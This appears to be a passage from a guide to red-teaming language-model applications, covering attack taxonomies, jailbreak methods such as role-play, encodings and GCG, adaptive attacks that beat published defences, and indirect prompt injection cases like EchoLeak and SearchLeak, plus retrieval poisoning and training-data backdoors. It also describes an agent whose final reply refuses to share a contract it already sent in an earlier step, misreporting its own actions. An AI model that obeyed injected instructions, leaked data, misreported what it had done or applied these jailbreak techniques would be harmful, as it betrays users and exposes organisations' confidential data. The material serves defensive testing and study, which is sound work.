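NIST's taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), is mainly for agreeing on terms. It classifies attacks by the type of machine learning, the stage of the system's life cycle, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. It covers image classifiers and other systems as well as language models. NIST planned yearly updates, but the OECD's policy database entry, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026), still listed the March 2025 edition after an analyst updated the entry in May 2026.

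In the poisoned price list example, a developer could use the OWASP lists to see that the assistant's permissions need attention. A defender could use ATLAS to re-enact the attack step by step and check whether it triggers an alarm. A researcher could use NIST's terms to record that the attacker acted after deployment, could supply a document but not use the assistant, and wanted confidential data. None of the four is a safety certification, and CyberSaint's *What is the OWASP Top 10 for LLM and Agentic AI* notes that neither OWASP list is a compliance framework.

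The table combines the main categories from these catalogues. Attacks on the training pipeline happen before the five levels apply, and someone testing the finished product sees only their effects.

| Category | Plain definition | Where it chiefly arises | Harm it leads to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | A user gets the model to produce what its rules forbid | Prompt | Abusive text or dangerous instructions |
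| Extraction | Someone questions the model to obtain training data, hidden instructions or a copy of the model | Prompt | Loss of privacy or trade secrets |
| Evasion | Someone alters an input so that a model misclassifies it | Prompt | A phishing page passes as genuine |
| Direct prompt injection | A user types text that makes the application follow instructions it should not obey | Prompt | The user gets data or services meant for others |
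| Indirect prompt injection | Such text arrives in other content, such as a document | Pipeline | An innocent user's assistant leaks data or takes unwanted actions |
| Retrieval poisoning | Someone plants or edits documents that the search will fetch | Pipeline | False answers and bad decisions |
| Improper output handling | Software displays or runs the model's output without checking it | Pipeline | Malicious links or code reach other systems |
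| Training-data poisoning | Someone tampers with the data from which a model learns | Training pipeline | Hidden faults in every product that uses the model |
| Supply-chain compromise | A model, library or plugin from a supplier contains something harmful | Training pipeline or plugin | An attacker gains a way into the system |
| Tool misuse | The model calls a tool in a harmful way and the tool complies | Plugin | Sent, changed or deleted data |
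| Goal hijacking | Someone diverts an agent from its user's goal to another one | Agent | A series of actions that serve the attacker |
| Memory poisoning | Someone gets false information or instructions into an agent's stored memory | Agent | Harm that recurs in later tasks |
| Cascading failure | One component's error spreads to others that rely on it | System dynamics | A small mistake affects a whole organisation |
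| Denial of service | Requests use up the system's capacity | Pipeline | Other users can't work |
| Runaway cost | A system keeps consuming paid resources without an effective limit | Agent | Large bills |

### Denial of service and runaway cost

A few requests may be enough to overload a language model, unlike an ordinary website, which attackers usually bring down with a flood of them. The computation each request needs depends on how many tokens the model reads and writes. Reasoning models write at length before they answer, so even a short reply may take thousands of tokens.

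Runaway cost damages the budget, though the service may keep running. Security specialists call it "denial of wallet" when an attacker causes it deliberately. Suppose a provider charges $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written. An ordinary request that reads 2,000 tokens and writes 300 costs 0.7 cents. A request with a very long attachment might read 200,000 tokens, write 20,000 and cost 60 cents, about 86 times as much. An employee limited to 100 requests a day could therefore spend 70 cents on ordinary requests or $60 on long ones.

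Agents make this worse because the model typically rereads the accumulated context at every step. If the context starts at 5,000 tokens and each step adds 2,000, the model reads 5,000n + 2,000 × n(n − 1)/2 tokens over n steps. That is 140,000 tokens for 10 steps and 10.4 million for 100, or about 74 times as many tokens for ten times as many steps. Discounts for repeated text and software that trims old text can lower the bill, but an agent that keeps retrying a broken tool can still run up a large one, even without an attack.

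In its 2025 list, OWASP widened its entry on denial of service into "unbounded consumption", which includes denial of wallet, according to Tenable's *What You Must Know About the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications*. OWASP moved the entry from tenth to sixth in the 2026 edition. Cyber Security News connects the rise with reasoning models, models that process images and sound, and shared computing clusters.

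The usual defence is to set limits. OWASP's *Input threats* recommends one limit for each user and another for all users together, in case an attacker spreads requests over many accounts. Agents also need caps on tool calls and steps. Cloud Security Alliance's *The OWASP Top 10 for LLMs* adds manual approval for expensive actions. Limits can also cause harm. If the company sets only a total spending cap, one attacker can use it up and shut out everyone else, so the attack causes denial of service instead of runaway cost. In an ambulance dispatch system, a strict limit could block a real emergency.

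A red team can test the limits without overloading the live service or spending the client's money. It might give a copy of the email assistant a budget of $20, start an expensive task and see whether the software stops the agent at $20 or merely sends an alert while the agent carries on. The level of the finding depends on which limit is missing:

- If the service accepts attachments of any length, the weakness is in the pipeline.
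- If a tool can start paid jobs without a quota, the weakness is in the plugin.
- If the assistant never stops retrying, the weakness is in the agent.
- If two assistants answer each other's thank-you notes all night, the weakness is in the system dynamics.

### What the catalogues leave out

The catalogues chiefly describe attacks, so they are a poor guide to harm that occurs without an attacker. The OWASP LLM list is a partial exception, since it includes misinformation and high running costs, which can both arise in ordinary use. ATLAS is less help, as two of the Microsoft tests show. For the test of whether an image generator might favour men when depicting bosses, Bullwinkel and colleagues list only one ATLAS technique, access to the model, which describes how the testers reached it and not the possible bias in its pictures. They classify the conversations with distressed users as "defense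 evasion", although these users aren't trying to evade anything.

General lists also can't include every harm that depends on where a company uses a model. OWASP gives the example of a car dealership's chatbot that quotes a price. The same price would be harmless in a novel, but the dealer might have to honour it. To find such cases, Bullwinkel and colleagues start from the possible harm and work back to how it could happen.

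Some harms show up only when testers compare many outputs. The email assistant might write warmer replies to customers with familiar surnames than to those with foreign ones. Each email could be polite and accurate, and involve no injected text or misused tool, so a team that tested only for the attacks in the table would probably never compare them. OWASP advises testers to list the categories they did not test and to treat those gaps as findings, but this does not cover gaps the team hasn't thought of.

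## Testing the model through its prompts

With nothing more than the chat window, a tester can look for jailbreaks, direct prompt injection and extraction.

### Why jailbreaks work

Providers train a model to refuse harmful requests by showing it examples, but the examples can't cover every way of asking. Most jailbreaks keep the harmful request and change how it looks. In *SoK*, a survey of the research since 2022, Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026) count 116 different attacks, which are variations on a few basic ideas.

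In role-play and false-context attacks, the user presents the request as part of something legitimate, such as a novel or a security exercise. The same content may be acceptable in one setting and harmful in another, and the model can't check which setting is real. Ready-made personas, which are saved prompts telling the model to play a character without rules, have become less effective. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) dropped them from its tests because they did worse than the baseline on GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, probably because developers had trained those models against fixed personas. A context invented for a particular request is harder to train against.

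Prompts written in an encoding or a less-used language can get past a model's safety training if the model understands them but the training didn't cover them. For example, a model may read base64, a code that represents data as ordinary letters and digits, but have seen few examples of refusing a request written in it. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that a small model may not understand base64 at all, so testing it that way would waste time. Greater ability can make a model easier to attack. In the team's tests of the Phi-3 models, the larger ones generally followed instructions better, which may have made them more likely to follow a jailbreak.

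Disguising a jailbreak can make the model's answers worse. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tried two attacks that split a request into fragments and had the model disguise its answer. Claude Opus 4's score on a set of hard science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one attack and to 49% under the other. A judge should therefore check the quality of a jailbroken answer, as well as whether the model gave one.

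In gradual persuasion, the user begins with something harmless and moves towards the forbidden content in small steps over several turns, often by asking the model to build on its own replies. Each message looks acceptable alone, and the earlier replies in the context window make the next message look like a natural continuation. Mia and colleagues describe a variant that splits a harmful question into pieces and has the model put them back together. Another variant gives a reasoning model a long stretch of harmless reasoning, which weakens its tendency to refuse.

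Computed inputs are usually strings that no person would write. The best-known method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), adds a short string of tokens to the request and improves it by trial:

1. A program uses the model's internal numbers to calculate which token replacements should make a forbidden answer more likely.
2. It tries many of these replacements and measures the result of each.
3. It keeps the best string and starts again.

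Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, report that a program needs 500 rounds of 512 queries, or 256,000 in total, to compute an attack string of only 20 tokens. Safety training mostly uses text that people might write, which leaves a huge number of other strings for the program to search. The search needs full access to the model, which most commercial services don't allow, but an attacker can work around this by computing the string on an open model and trying it on a closed one.

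Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend starting with simple techniques, which in their experience often work as well as computed attacks and sometimes better. Handwritten jailbreaks are also much more common on internet forums, so a real attacker is more likely to use one.

### Microsoft's image jailbreak

Microsoft's red team tested whether a vision language model, which takes an image and a text prompt and replies in text, would help with illegal activities. When testers typed a request for such help, the model usually refused. They then wrote malicious instructions on an image and sent it to the model, which often complied.

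The model had learned the rule, since it usually refused typed requests, and it could read the words in the picture, since it acted on them. But it had not learned to apply the rule to text in images, which Bullwinkel and colleagues attribute to insufficient safety training. They report no success rates, only that the model "usually" refused and "often" complied, so nobody can use the case to compare this model with another.

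A team repeating the test could send each request twice, once as text and once in an image, and add some harmless instructions in images to confirm that the model reads them. Promptfoo's *LLM Security Database* describes a later study in which harmful instructions drawn as flowcharts in several languages got past safeguards more often than the same instructions in plain text. If the email assistant accepts photographs, a test that uses only typed requests leaves out one of its inputs.

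Bullwinkel and colleagues follow ATLAS in classifying this case as prompt injection. Under the definition used here, it is a jailbreak because the user supplies the image and wants the forbidden answer.

### A jailbreak and a direct injection on the email assistant

Suppose an employee asks the assistant for a threatening letter to a colleague, and it refuses. He then says the letter is a prop for the office play, and the assistant writes it. This is a jailbreak, because he has obtained content that the model's rules forbid.

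Another employee wants the assistant to send the company's unpublished price list to her private mailbox, which the system prompt forbids. She types a fake notice from the IT department saying the restriction no longer applies to her, and the assistant agrees to send the list. This is direct prompt injection. A price list is harmless text that any model may write, but the application followed an instruction it should have rejected.

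Jailbreaks and prompt injections can overlap, since a false notice could also persuade the assistant to write the threatening letter. Researchers also define the terms differently. Nasr and colleagues use "jailbreak" for a user working against the model's designer and "prompt injection" for an outsider working against the user, so they wouldn't count the price list as an injection. Mia and colleagues count an injection as a jailbreak if it bypasses an explicit safety policy. A report should state its definitions before it gives separate totals.

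### Extraction and copying

An attacker can also use prompts to learn something about the system. Four kinds of attack do this, and they expose different things.

System-prompt extraction means getting the model to repeat its standing instructions. These may reveal the names of its tools and the wording of its restrictions, which helps an attacker plan the next attempt. The prompt may already be public. *Claude Opus 4.5*, by thezvi, links to the version Anthropic publishes and to what a jailbreaker known as Pliny says is that model's system prompt. A model can invent convincing instructions, so the tester should compare its answer with the real ones, which the company has on file. A leak is serious if the prompt contains a password or the developer relies on its wording staying secret.

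In training-data extraction, the attacker gets the model to reproduce text it memorised during training, such as a person's address. The provider has to deal with this unless the company has trained the model further on its own email. In that case, anyone who can use the assistant might be able to extract a colleague's messages. The company can test for this by adding distinctive made-up sentences to the training data and trying to extract them after training.

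Membership inference has a narrower goal: finding out whether the model was trained on a text the attacker already has. Models tend to give a higher probability to text they were trained on, so the attacker compares the model's score for this text with its scores for similar ones. If the training data consisted of disciplinary letters, merely learning that it included a particular person's letter would harm that person. The result is harder to interpret for a model trained on much of the internet, where near-copies of the same passage may appear on many pages.

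To copy a model, an attacker sends it many queries and trains another model on the replies. The copy won't be exact, but it may reproduce abilities that were expensive to develop. The attacker can also use the copy to prepare attacks without the provider noticing.

### Why a fixed list overstates safety

A good score on any public benchmark may mean only that the developer has dealt with the listed attacks. A real attacker who meets a refusal rewrites the prompt.

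Nasr and colleagues measured how much difference this makes. They took twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero, and chose the methods most likely to break each one. All the methods were adaptive, so each new attempt drew on how the defended system had responded to earlier ones:

- One method was GCG, which they used against a single defence because they consider computed attacks still unreliable.
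- In another, they trained an attacking model by rewarding it for successful attempts. For each case it had 32 sessions of five tries, and training continued across sessions.
- In a search method, one language model rewrote the most promising attempts and another scored them, for up to 800 queries per case.
- They also ran a competition for people, with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

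| How the defence works | Defences tested | Result of the adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions, such as repeating the user's request after untrusted text | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Success rates above 95% |
| Training the model on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | Success rates of 96% to 100% |
| A separate model that flags suspicious text | Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard, Model Armor | About 90% or more for three, 71% for PIGuard |
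| A hidden check that the attacker isn't supposed to know about | Data Sentinel, MELON | Data Sentinel bypassed in every case; 76% for MELON, or 95% when the attacker knew how it worked |

MetaSecAlign had reported that AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded 2% of the time, but the search program raised the success rate to 96%. The search also worked against GPT-5 Mini with no added defence, succeeding in 75% of cases, while AgentDojo's standard fixed attack never succeeded. In the 29 situations that both people and the program attacked, at least one person always succeeded, while the program succeeded in 69%.

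These figures come from tests with a strong attacker. Nasr and colleagues deliberately allowed a lot of computing power, and their search used detectors' confidence scores, which an outsider usually can't see. The benchmarks also differed, so the percentages can't be used to rank the defences. Most of the tests involved instructions hidden in content that an agent reads. The researchers left out defences that fix an agent's plan before it reads such content, because the attack would fail by design in most of the chosen situations.

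A defence that a determined attacker can beat may still stop a casual one. In one contest, 11.1% of human submissions succeeded against an unprotected Gemini 2.5 Pro in reasoning mode, compared with 0.4% when MELON protected it. Other defences did less well, and submissions against Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded more often with PromptGuard than without it.

### Later defences

Researchers seem to have responded to these results with new defences and tougher tests rather than rebuttals. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) repeated the comparison on a small model, with several of the same defences. The highest success rate averaged 21.7% with fixed attacks and 41.8% with adaptive ones. The gap was smaller than the one Nasr and colleagues found, but in the same direction. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) cites other researchers who also achieved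 100% success against Circuit Breakers, after making three changes to an attack from the defence's original evaluation.

Some newer defences hold up better. *Steering Beyond the Support* (2026) reports that attacks on its method succeeded 7.1% of the time without adaptation and 15.5% when the attacker adapted to the defence. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) compared two training methods on the open model GPT-OSS-20B. The method that did better against fixed attacks did worse against adaptive ones, which succeeded 57.4% of the time against it and 37.0% against the other method.

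An adaptive attack can also fail because it was a poor attack. *RAISED* (2026) tried an automated attacker on its own defence, but in most set-ups the attacker never succeeded and so had no successes to learn from. The paper does not count this as evidence of robustness.

Anthropic's classifiers, programs that look for dangerous content, are the most heavily tested recent defence. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the first version. Cunningham and colleagues describe a newer one that reads each reply together with the request, which makes a disguised answer easier to recognise. People spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking Claude Sonnet 4.5 behind this newer system, in about 198,000 attempts, looking for a single method that would work on eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

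Language models graded each answer against a list of details for that question. An answer counted as a success if it contained at least half as much of the listed detail as an unguarded model's answer. One method succeeded on more than five of the eight questions, after 30 hours of work, and none succeeded on all of them.

This is strong evidence, but it covers only one subject area and a model with guardrails around it. It also depends on who took part. Participants in Anthropic's paid programme had also failed to find a method that worked on all eight questions against an earlier version, but experts outside the programme found one, with considerable effort and automated tools.

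### Current jailbreak results

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026), an independent study, tested three Anthropic models with 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories, from fraud to child safety. The attacker was an open model without the usual refusals, and no human expert helped it.

In the tree search, the attacker wrote several versions of a prompt, dropped the weak ones and developed the rest, for up to three rounds. In repeated rewriting, it revised a prompt up to 12 times in each of eight parallel attempts. The persuasive rewrite was a single attempt with no feedback, and the fixed disguises included encodings and ready-made role-play. An apparent success counted only if at least four of five models from different companies rated the reply harmful.

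| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| Repeated rewriting (part of the list only) | 7.66% | 4.70% | Not run |
| One persuasive rewrite | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Fixed disguises | 0.17% | 0.04% | Not run |

Against Opus 4.8, the tree search succeeded about 50 times as often as the fixed disguises. A company that tried only the disguises would have thought the model almost impossible to jailbreak. The averages also don't show which topics a model is weak on. Across the tree search and the persuasive rewrite, 45.6% of attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded when the request concerned psychological manipulation.

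Fable 5 led in the tree search partly because it often gave no reply. It answered 56.1% of the prompts in the tree search and persuasive rewrite, compared with 91.0% for Opus 4.8. Among the tree-search prompts each model answered, the attack success rates were nearly equal, at 9.7% for Fable 5 and 10.1% for Opus 4.8. Fable 5.1 faced a newer attacking model than the other two, so Franco is more confident about which Fable model did better than about the size of the difference.

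The measured success rate also depends on how replies are judged. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026), the first edition of the same research, used a majority vote of three judges and put the strongest attack on Opus 4.8 at about 11% instead of 8.5%. In a small sample, roughly a fifth of the confirmed replies opened with refusing, defensive or educational language. Many of these then supplied what the attacker wanted, so a judge reading only the first lines would have missed them. Nobody has checked the judges' verdicts by hand on a large scale.

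Developers publish their own figures, but these are hard to compare. VentureBeat's *Anthropic vs OpenAI red teaming methods reveal different security priorities* contrasts the documents for two older models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. Anthropic reported success rates over campaigns of 200 attempts by a trained attacker, while OpenAI reported jailbreak resistance by a different method. Neither company's percentage is very informative without the number of attempts and the judge's rule.

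### What a good result supports

Suppose an adaptive program attacks the email assistant's model with 500 harmful requests, using up to 800 queries for each, and the judge confirms no jailbreaks. The company can then say that this version of the model resisted these attempts with this system prompt and these settings. How far the company can generalise from that depends on the statistics of repeated attempts. The result may not hold after the provider's next update. In Franco's study, the combined success rate for the tree search and the persuasive rewrite fell from 5.76% for Opus 4.8 to 2.72% for Fable 5, then rose to 8.19% for Fable 5.1.

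The company also can't tell from the result how much damage a failure would do. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that the same model might help someone write fiction or summarise patient records, and that a mistake is far more dangerous in the records. The result also doesn't show which files the document search can open, where the assistant's data goes or which addresses the sending function accepts.

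Even a refusal may be misleading once the model has tools. Mia and colleagues tested jailbreak defences inside an agent and found that its final reply could be safe even when its planning, memory or tool use was not. For example, the email assistant might tell the user it can't share the contract when it has already sent it in an earlier step.

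## Testing the pipeline around the model

An employee types one sentence asking the email assistant to summarise this week's mail about an office move. Before the model runs, the software adds thousands of words, many of them written by people outside the company. More software handles the model's answer before she sees it.

### One request, step by step

The input filter comes first, screening the employee's message and, in a sensible design, the incoming mail that the assistant will read. Anyone who can send her an email controls its wording and formatting, and can use both to try to fool the filter. IT Brew's *Threat actors tailor prompt-injection tricks* reports that phishers have hidden long harmless passages, in one case a whole romance novel, in type too small to see, apparently so that an AI-based spam filter would judge the message innocent. Sublime Security, the company that found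 these emails, did not see the trick work. A tester sends the same instruction disguised in several ways, and sends it through the mail server because text pasted straight into the model bypasses the filter.

Retrieval then searches an index of mail and documents. An attacker can influence the content that gets into the index, such as a shared file, a wiki page or a comment on a support ticket. The tester plants one document that should rank high in the search and one that should rank low, because a later sorting step may move the low-ranked document up. OWASP also recommends deleting or restricting a file and checking that it disappears from the index and any saved search results.

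Next, the software assembles the context window from the system prompt, the request and the retrieved passages. An attacker controls the text inside some of those passages and perhaps their labels too. If the software copies an author's name from the file, an outsider may be able to make a memo look like it came from the finance department. With the developers' help, the tester reads the assembled text and checks whether the software marks outside material and whether someone could forge the marks.

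The model reads all its input at once. Bullwinkel and colleagues advise developers to assume that a model given untrusted input can produce any output, and that private information in its input can appear in its output. On that assumption, a tester can replace the model with a short script that always returns a harmful answer and see how the rest of the pipeline handles it.

The output filter should catch that answer. The tester varies the answer's format as well as its content, because a filter may recognise a forbidden link written one way and miss it written another. Finally, the display turns the text into a formatted page with links and images. An attacker who has influenced the answer may then influence the employee's browser, so the tester watches the network traffic to check whether just displaying a reply makes the browser contact an outside server.

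### Instructions that arrive in other content

Early research on prompt injection assumed that the attacker was the person typing. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, dropped that assumption and introduced the term "indirect prompt injection". They planted instructions in material that an application was likely to read, and showed that this worked against Microsoft's Bing Chat and against test applications they had built on GPT-4. Bing Chat could read the web page open in a user's browser, including text the user couldn't see.

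They also described how an attacker can email instructions to an assistant, put them in public code that a programming assistant will read, or get a user to copy text containing them from a website into a chatbot. A short instruction can tell the model to fetch a longer one from elsewhere, so the part that a filter inspects may look trivial.

Three years later, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses for such instructions. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, they report 12,075 confirmed injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages per million addresses. Site operators had planted about four fifths of these injections themselves. In a wider collection that also included injections from two other search services, common aims were to protect a site's content from AI programs, to detect those programs and to improve somebody's reputation.

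Few of the injections worked. In 5,200 trials with 13 models, compliance peaked at 8%, among smaller models that received the page as plain text. It fell to between 0.2% and 1.1% when the page kept its structure, which contains clues to where a sentence came from, such as a hidden comment. These figures are a poor guide to what a determined attacker could achieve, because the researchers searched for injections using 3,963 known phrases, such as commands to ignore earlier instructions. They would have missed an injection written like an ordinary business email. Most of the injections they tested also came from a handful of crude templates.

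In October 2026 the security company Barracuda described attacks using phishing emails that carried both a trap for the human reader and hidden text for the assistant that summarises the inbox. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, the hidden text could make the assistant present the message as legitimate or urgent. Another email, an invoice, contained an instruction for the assistant to add a false task about changing a supplier's payment details. Barracuda, which sells email security, did not say how widespread the campaign was.

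A calendar invitation can serve the same purpose. The Hacker News' *Google Gemini Prompt Injection Flaw Exposed Private Calendar Data via Malicious Invites* (2026) describes a now-fixed flaw that researchers at Miggo Security found in Google's Gemini assistant. An invitation contained instructions that had no effect until the user asked an innocent question about her schedule. Gemini then wrote a summary of her private meetings into a new calendar event, which the attacker could read under many companies' settings.

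### EchoLeak

In January 2025 Aim Labs, the research group of a security company, reported to Microsoft that an outsider could steal data from Microsoft 365 Copilot by sending one email. Copilot answers employees' questions from their mail, files and chats. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) is Aim Labs' account of the attack. The attack worked when the victim asked Copilot a question that caused it to retrieve the email. It is called "zero-click" because she didn't have to open the email or click on anything.

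The attack needed a weakness at every stage of the pipeline:

| Stage | What should have stopped the attack | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Input filter | A classifier that looks for prompt injection | The email read like a request to a human colleague, and the classifier passed it |
| Retrieval | A barrier between outside mail and internal files | The email covered many office topics, so questions on any of them could bring it up |
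| Model | Training to ignore instructions in retrieved text | The model put the most sensitive information it could find into a web address |
| Output filter | A rule that removes links to outside sites | The rule missed a less common way of writing a link |
| Display | A list of sites from which the browser may load images | The browser loaded an "image" through a Microsoft Teams service on the list, which passed the request, and the stolen data, to the attacker's server |

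Only one of the weaknesses was in the model that wrote the answer. The link filter, the automatic loading of images and the list of permitted sites were ordinary web engineering, and a tester could have found the weaknesses in all three without a language model. To get past the list, the researchers first found a SharePoint service that would pass on the request, but it required the victim to accept an invitation. They kept looking until they found a Teams service that required nothing from her.

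Ravia nevertheless thinks the core problem is how the model handles its context. An email from outside the company made the model use internal data that the sender had no right to see, which Ravia calls an "LLM scope violation". The term usefully separates this attack from an injection that only makes a summary rude. Ravia's employer also sells a product to detect such violations. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about prompt injection, sees less novelty in EchoLeak and describes it as an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. He says a system is open to this kind of theft whenever it combines access to private data, exposure to malicious text and a way to send data out, a combination he calls the "lethal trifecta".

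Willison's version is more useful to a tester because it suggests three places to stop an attack. If the email assistant needs access to private data and must read mail from strangers, the company can still block the routes by which data could leave.

Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, and the details became public in June. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) calls it the first real-world zero-click prompt injection exploit in a production system. The attack was a demonstration against a real product, and Microsoft found no evidence that anyone had used it against a customer.

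A year later, researchers at the security company Varonis got data out of Copilot by a similar route. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes one AI-specific flaw chained with two classic web bugs. Underhill (2026), in *SearchLeak Flaw Exposed Sensitive Data in Microsoft 365 Copilot*, explains the steps:

1. The victim clicked on a link to a genuine Microsoft address. Part of the link contained instructions, which Copilot treated as her own request.
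2. Her browser briefly displayed Copilot's answer before the software had removed dangerous content from it, which was long enough for an image in the answer to send a request.
3. The request went to Bing's image search, which the list of permitted sites allowed, and Bing passed it on to the attacker.

Microsoft has patched this chain as well. Bing was already on the list of permitted sites that Ravia published in 2025, so a red team that had read about EchoLeak could have checked whether every other entry on the list would also fetch an address supplied by a stranger.

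### Poisoned documents and forgotten permissions

An attacker can also mislead the assistant without giving it any instructions, by putting false information in the document store, which is called poisoning. Suppose someone changes the removal firm's bank account number on the company wiki. An employee asks where to send the deposit, the search fetches the page, and the model repeats the number accurately. A filter that looks for instructions would miss the change because it contains none. The false page affects everyone whose question retrieves it until somebody corrects it.

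To test for this, OWASP advises making the change with the access a real attacker would have, then measuring how much the search results and answers shift. The tester might ask the same 50 questions before and after the edit. She could also repeat the test with a forged date or author, to see whether the assistant uses a false page over the true one when the false page has a newer date.

The document store can also reveal true information to the wrong person. A search index usually holds its own copy of the documents, and it also needs an up-to-date copy of the permissions. If the personnel department restricts a salary spreadsheet on Monday but the index does not update its permissions until Friday, any employee who asks about pay in between may receive the figures, even though the model has made no mistake. To check for this, the tester logs in as two employees with different rights, searches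 the index directly as each one, and compares the results with what the original file system would allow.

Microsoft had a milder failure of this kind in early 2026. ITPro's *Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails* reports that a coding error let Copilot Chat summarise messages labelled confidential in users' own drafts and sent mail, although company policies excluded them. Microsoft said that nobody gained access to information they weren't authorised to see. The failure was therefore in an exclusion rule rather than in access rights, but it still matters because once a confidential draft is in the context window, an instruction hidden in another message may be able to extract it.

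The index can also leak. It stores passages as embeddings, which look meaningless, so a company may guard a backup of the index less carefully than the original files. OWASP recommends trying to reconstruct the text from the embeddings.

### When other software trusts the output

Other programs sometimes use the model's answer too. The assistant might write a meeting title that a web calendar displays, or a search term that another program inserts into a database query. If the calendar treats the title as part of the page's code, any script in the title will run in the browser of everyone who opens the calendar. Developers have known for decades how to handle text from strangers safely, but they are more likely to forget these precautions with a model's output because it seems to come from their own system.

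A tester can check this with a harmless test, such as a title containing code that would turn a heading green. If the heading turns green, the calendar will run other code too. The fix belongs in the calendar, which should display all text literally instead of running any of it as code.

Even a safely displayed summary can harm a reader who trusts the assistant. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe a scammer's email with a hidden instruction to include a malicious link in the summary. An employee might ignore that link in a stranger's email but click on it when it appears in her assistant's summary. The tester therefore also checks whether the summary shows who supplied each link.

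Other parts of an AI product can fail without involving a model's output. Microsoft's testers attacked the video-processing application through its outdated FFmpeg component without writing a prompt. They scanned the application's services and uploaded a playlist file. The flaw was server-side request forgery, in which an outsider gets a server to send a request on their behalf. The server is inside the company's network, so it may reach machines that the outsider can't.

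The same kind of flaw completed both Copilot attacks. Underhill uses the term for the step through Bing, and Reddy and Gujral classify the step through Teams the same way. A team with nobody who knows web security might discover that a model obeys hidden text and stop there, without learning whether data could leave the organization. When listing the parts of a pipeline, the team should mark every component that fetches content from an address, including those that handle video, link previews and imported documents.

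### The training pipeline

The application's pipeline runs whenever someone uses the email assistant. The training pipeline ran earlier, mostly at the provider. It included collecting data, training the model on it and packaging the result as a file. An attacker who interferes with that pipeline can affect every product built on the model.

An attacker can publish documents that a model's provider will collect as training data. These may teach the model a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) added poisoned documents to the training data of models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). About 250 documents were enough to create a backdoor at every size, although the largest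 model trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest.

This result contradicted the common assumption that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models very hard to poison. But the main backdoor only made the models produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. A much larger model might not learn something more dangerous from 250 documents, and the behaviour might not survive the provider's later training.

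An attacker could also alter a finished model's parameters and publish the file under a familiar name. Some file formats can also contain code that runs when a computer loads the model, so the attack may succeed before anyone types a prompt. Formats that store only the parameters and their descriptions avoid this danger, but the parameters may still contain a backdoor.

A first engagement rarely tests for poisoned training data, mainly because the company deploying a model can't see the data or retrain the model. Searching for a backdoor from the outside is also close to hopeless. A three-token trigger drawn from a vocabulary of 50,000 has 125 trillion possibilities, and a program testing 1,000 a second would need about 4,000 years to try them all. OWASP treats the search for permanently altered behaviour as part of validating a model's performance, separate from simulated attacks.

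If the company downloads a model, it can do some easier checks. It can confirm the publisher, choose a file format that can't run code, and compare the file's checksum (a short value computed from the file's contents) with the one the provider published. A matching checksum shows that nobody changed the file after the provider computed the value, but not whether the model was trained on poisoned data. If the company trains the model further on its own mail, it also has a training pipeline, and the engagement should cover who can add material to it.

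### What each defence leaves open

Input screening is most reliable when it removes things that no honest sender needs. Barracuda recommends stripping out hidden elements and invisible characters before a message reaches the assistant. The order of the steps matters because converting a web page to plain text first turns hidden sentences into ordinary ones and removes the clues that lowered compliance in Khodayari and colleagues' trials. Screening for meaning is much harder because an email asking a colleague to compile some files is normal office correspondence, and the EchoLeak email got through by looking like such a request.

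There are two ways to separate trusted from untrusted text. Reddy and Gujral suggest wrapping outside content in tags and instructing the model never to obey anything between them. They think strict separation could have blocked EchoLeak. Tags alone probably wouldn't stop an attacker who adapts, because they work only if the model follows that instruction. Nasr and colleagues defeated a marking defence of this kind with adaptive attacks. The stricter method is to keep outside mail out of the context window whenever internal files are in it. Then an outsider's email can't reach the files, whatever the model does. But the email assistant could no longer use the contract to answer a supplier's question, which is much of its purpose. Reddy and Gujral report that Microsoft added options to restrict Copilot's use of outside messages, so each customer can decide how much usefulness to give up.

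Access checks at retrieval are ordinary code, and they can reliably keep one employee from reading another's files. They didn't stop EchoLeak or SearchLeak because Copilot searches with the permissions of the employee using it, so it opened only files she was allowed to open. Companies often find that employees can read far more files than they need. Reducing that access limits the loss from such an attack, but it can't protect the files employees do need.

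Restricting the output can stop data theft even after the model has obeyed the attacker. The email assistant could show replies as plain text, without images or live links, so the browser would have nothing to load, but employees would find the replies less convenient. A list of permitted sites is more convenient, but it is only as safe as the least careful service on it. The Gemini case shows that data can also leave through a calendar entry, without any link or image, so the tools need their own limits.

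The wrong bank account number on the wiki would get past all four defences. It contains no instruction, the employee is entitled to read the page, and the answer is one line of plain text. Barracuda advises having a person approve payments and changes to supplier details, which helps only if that person checks the number with the supplier instead of asking the assistant.

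## Testing plugins and tools

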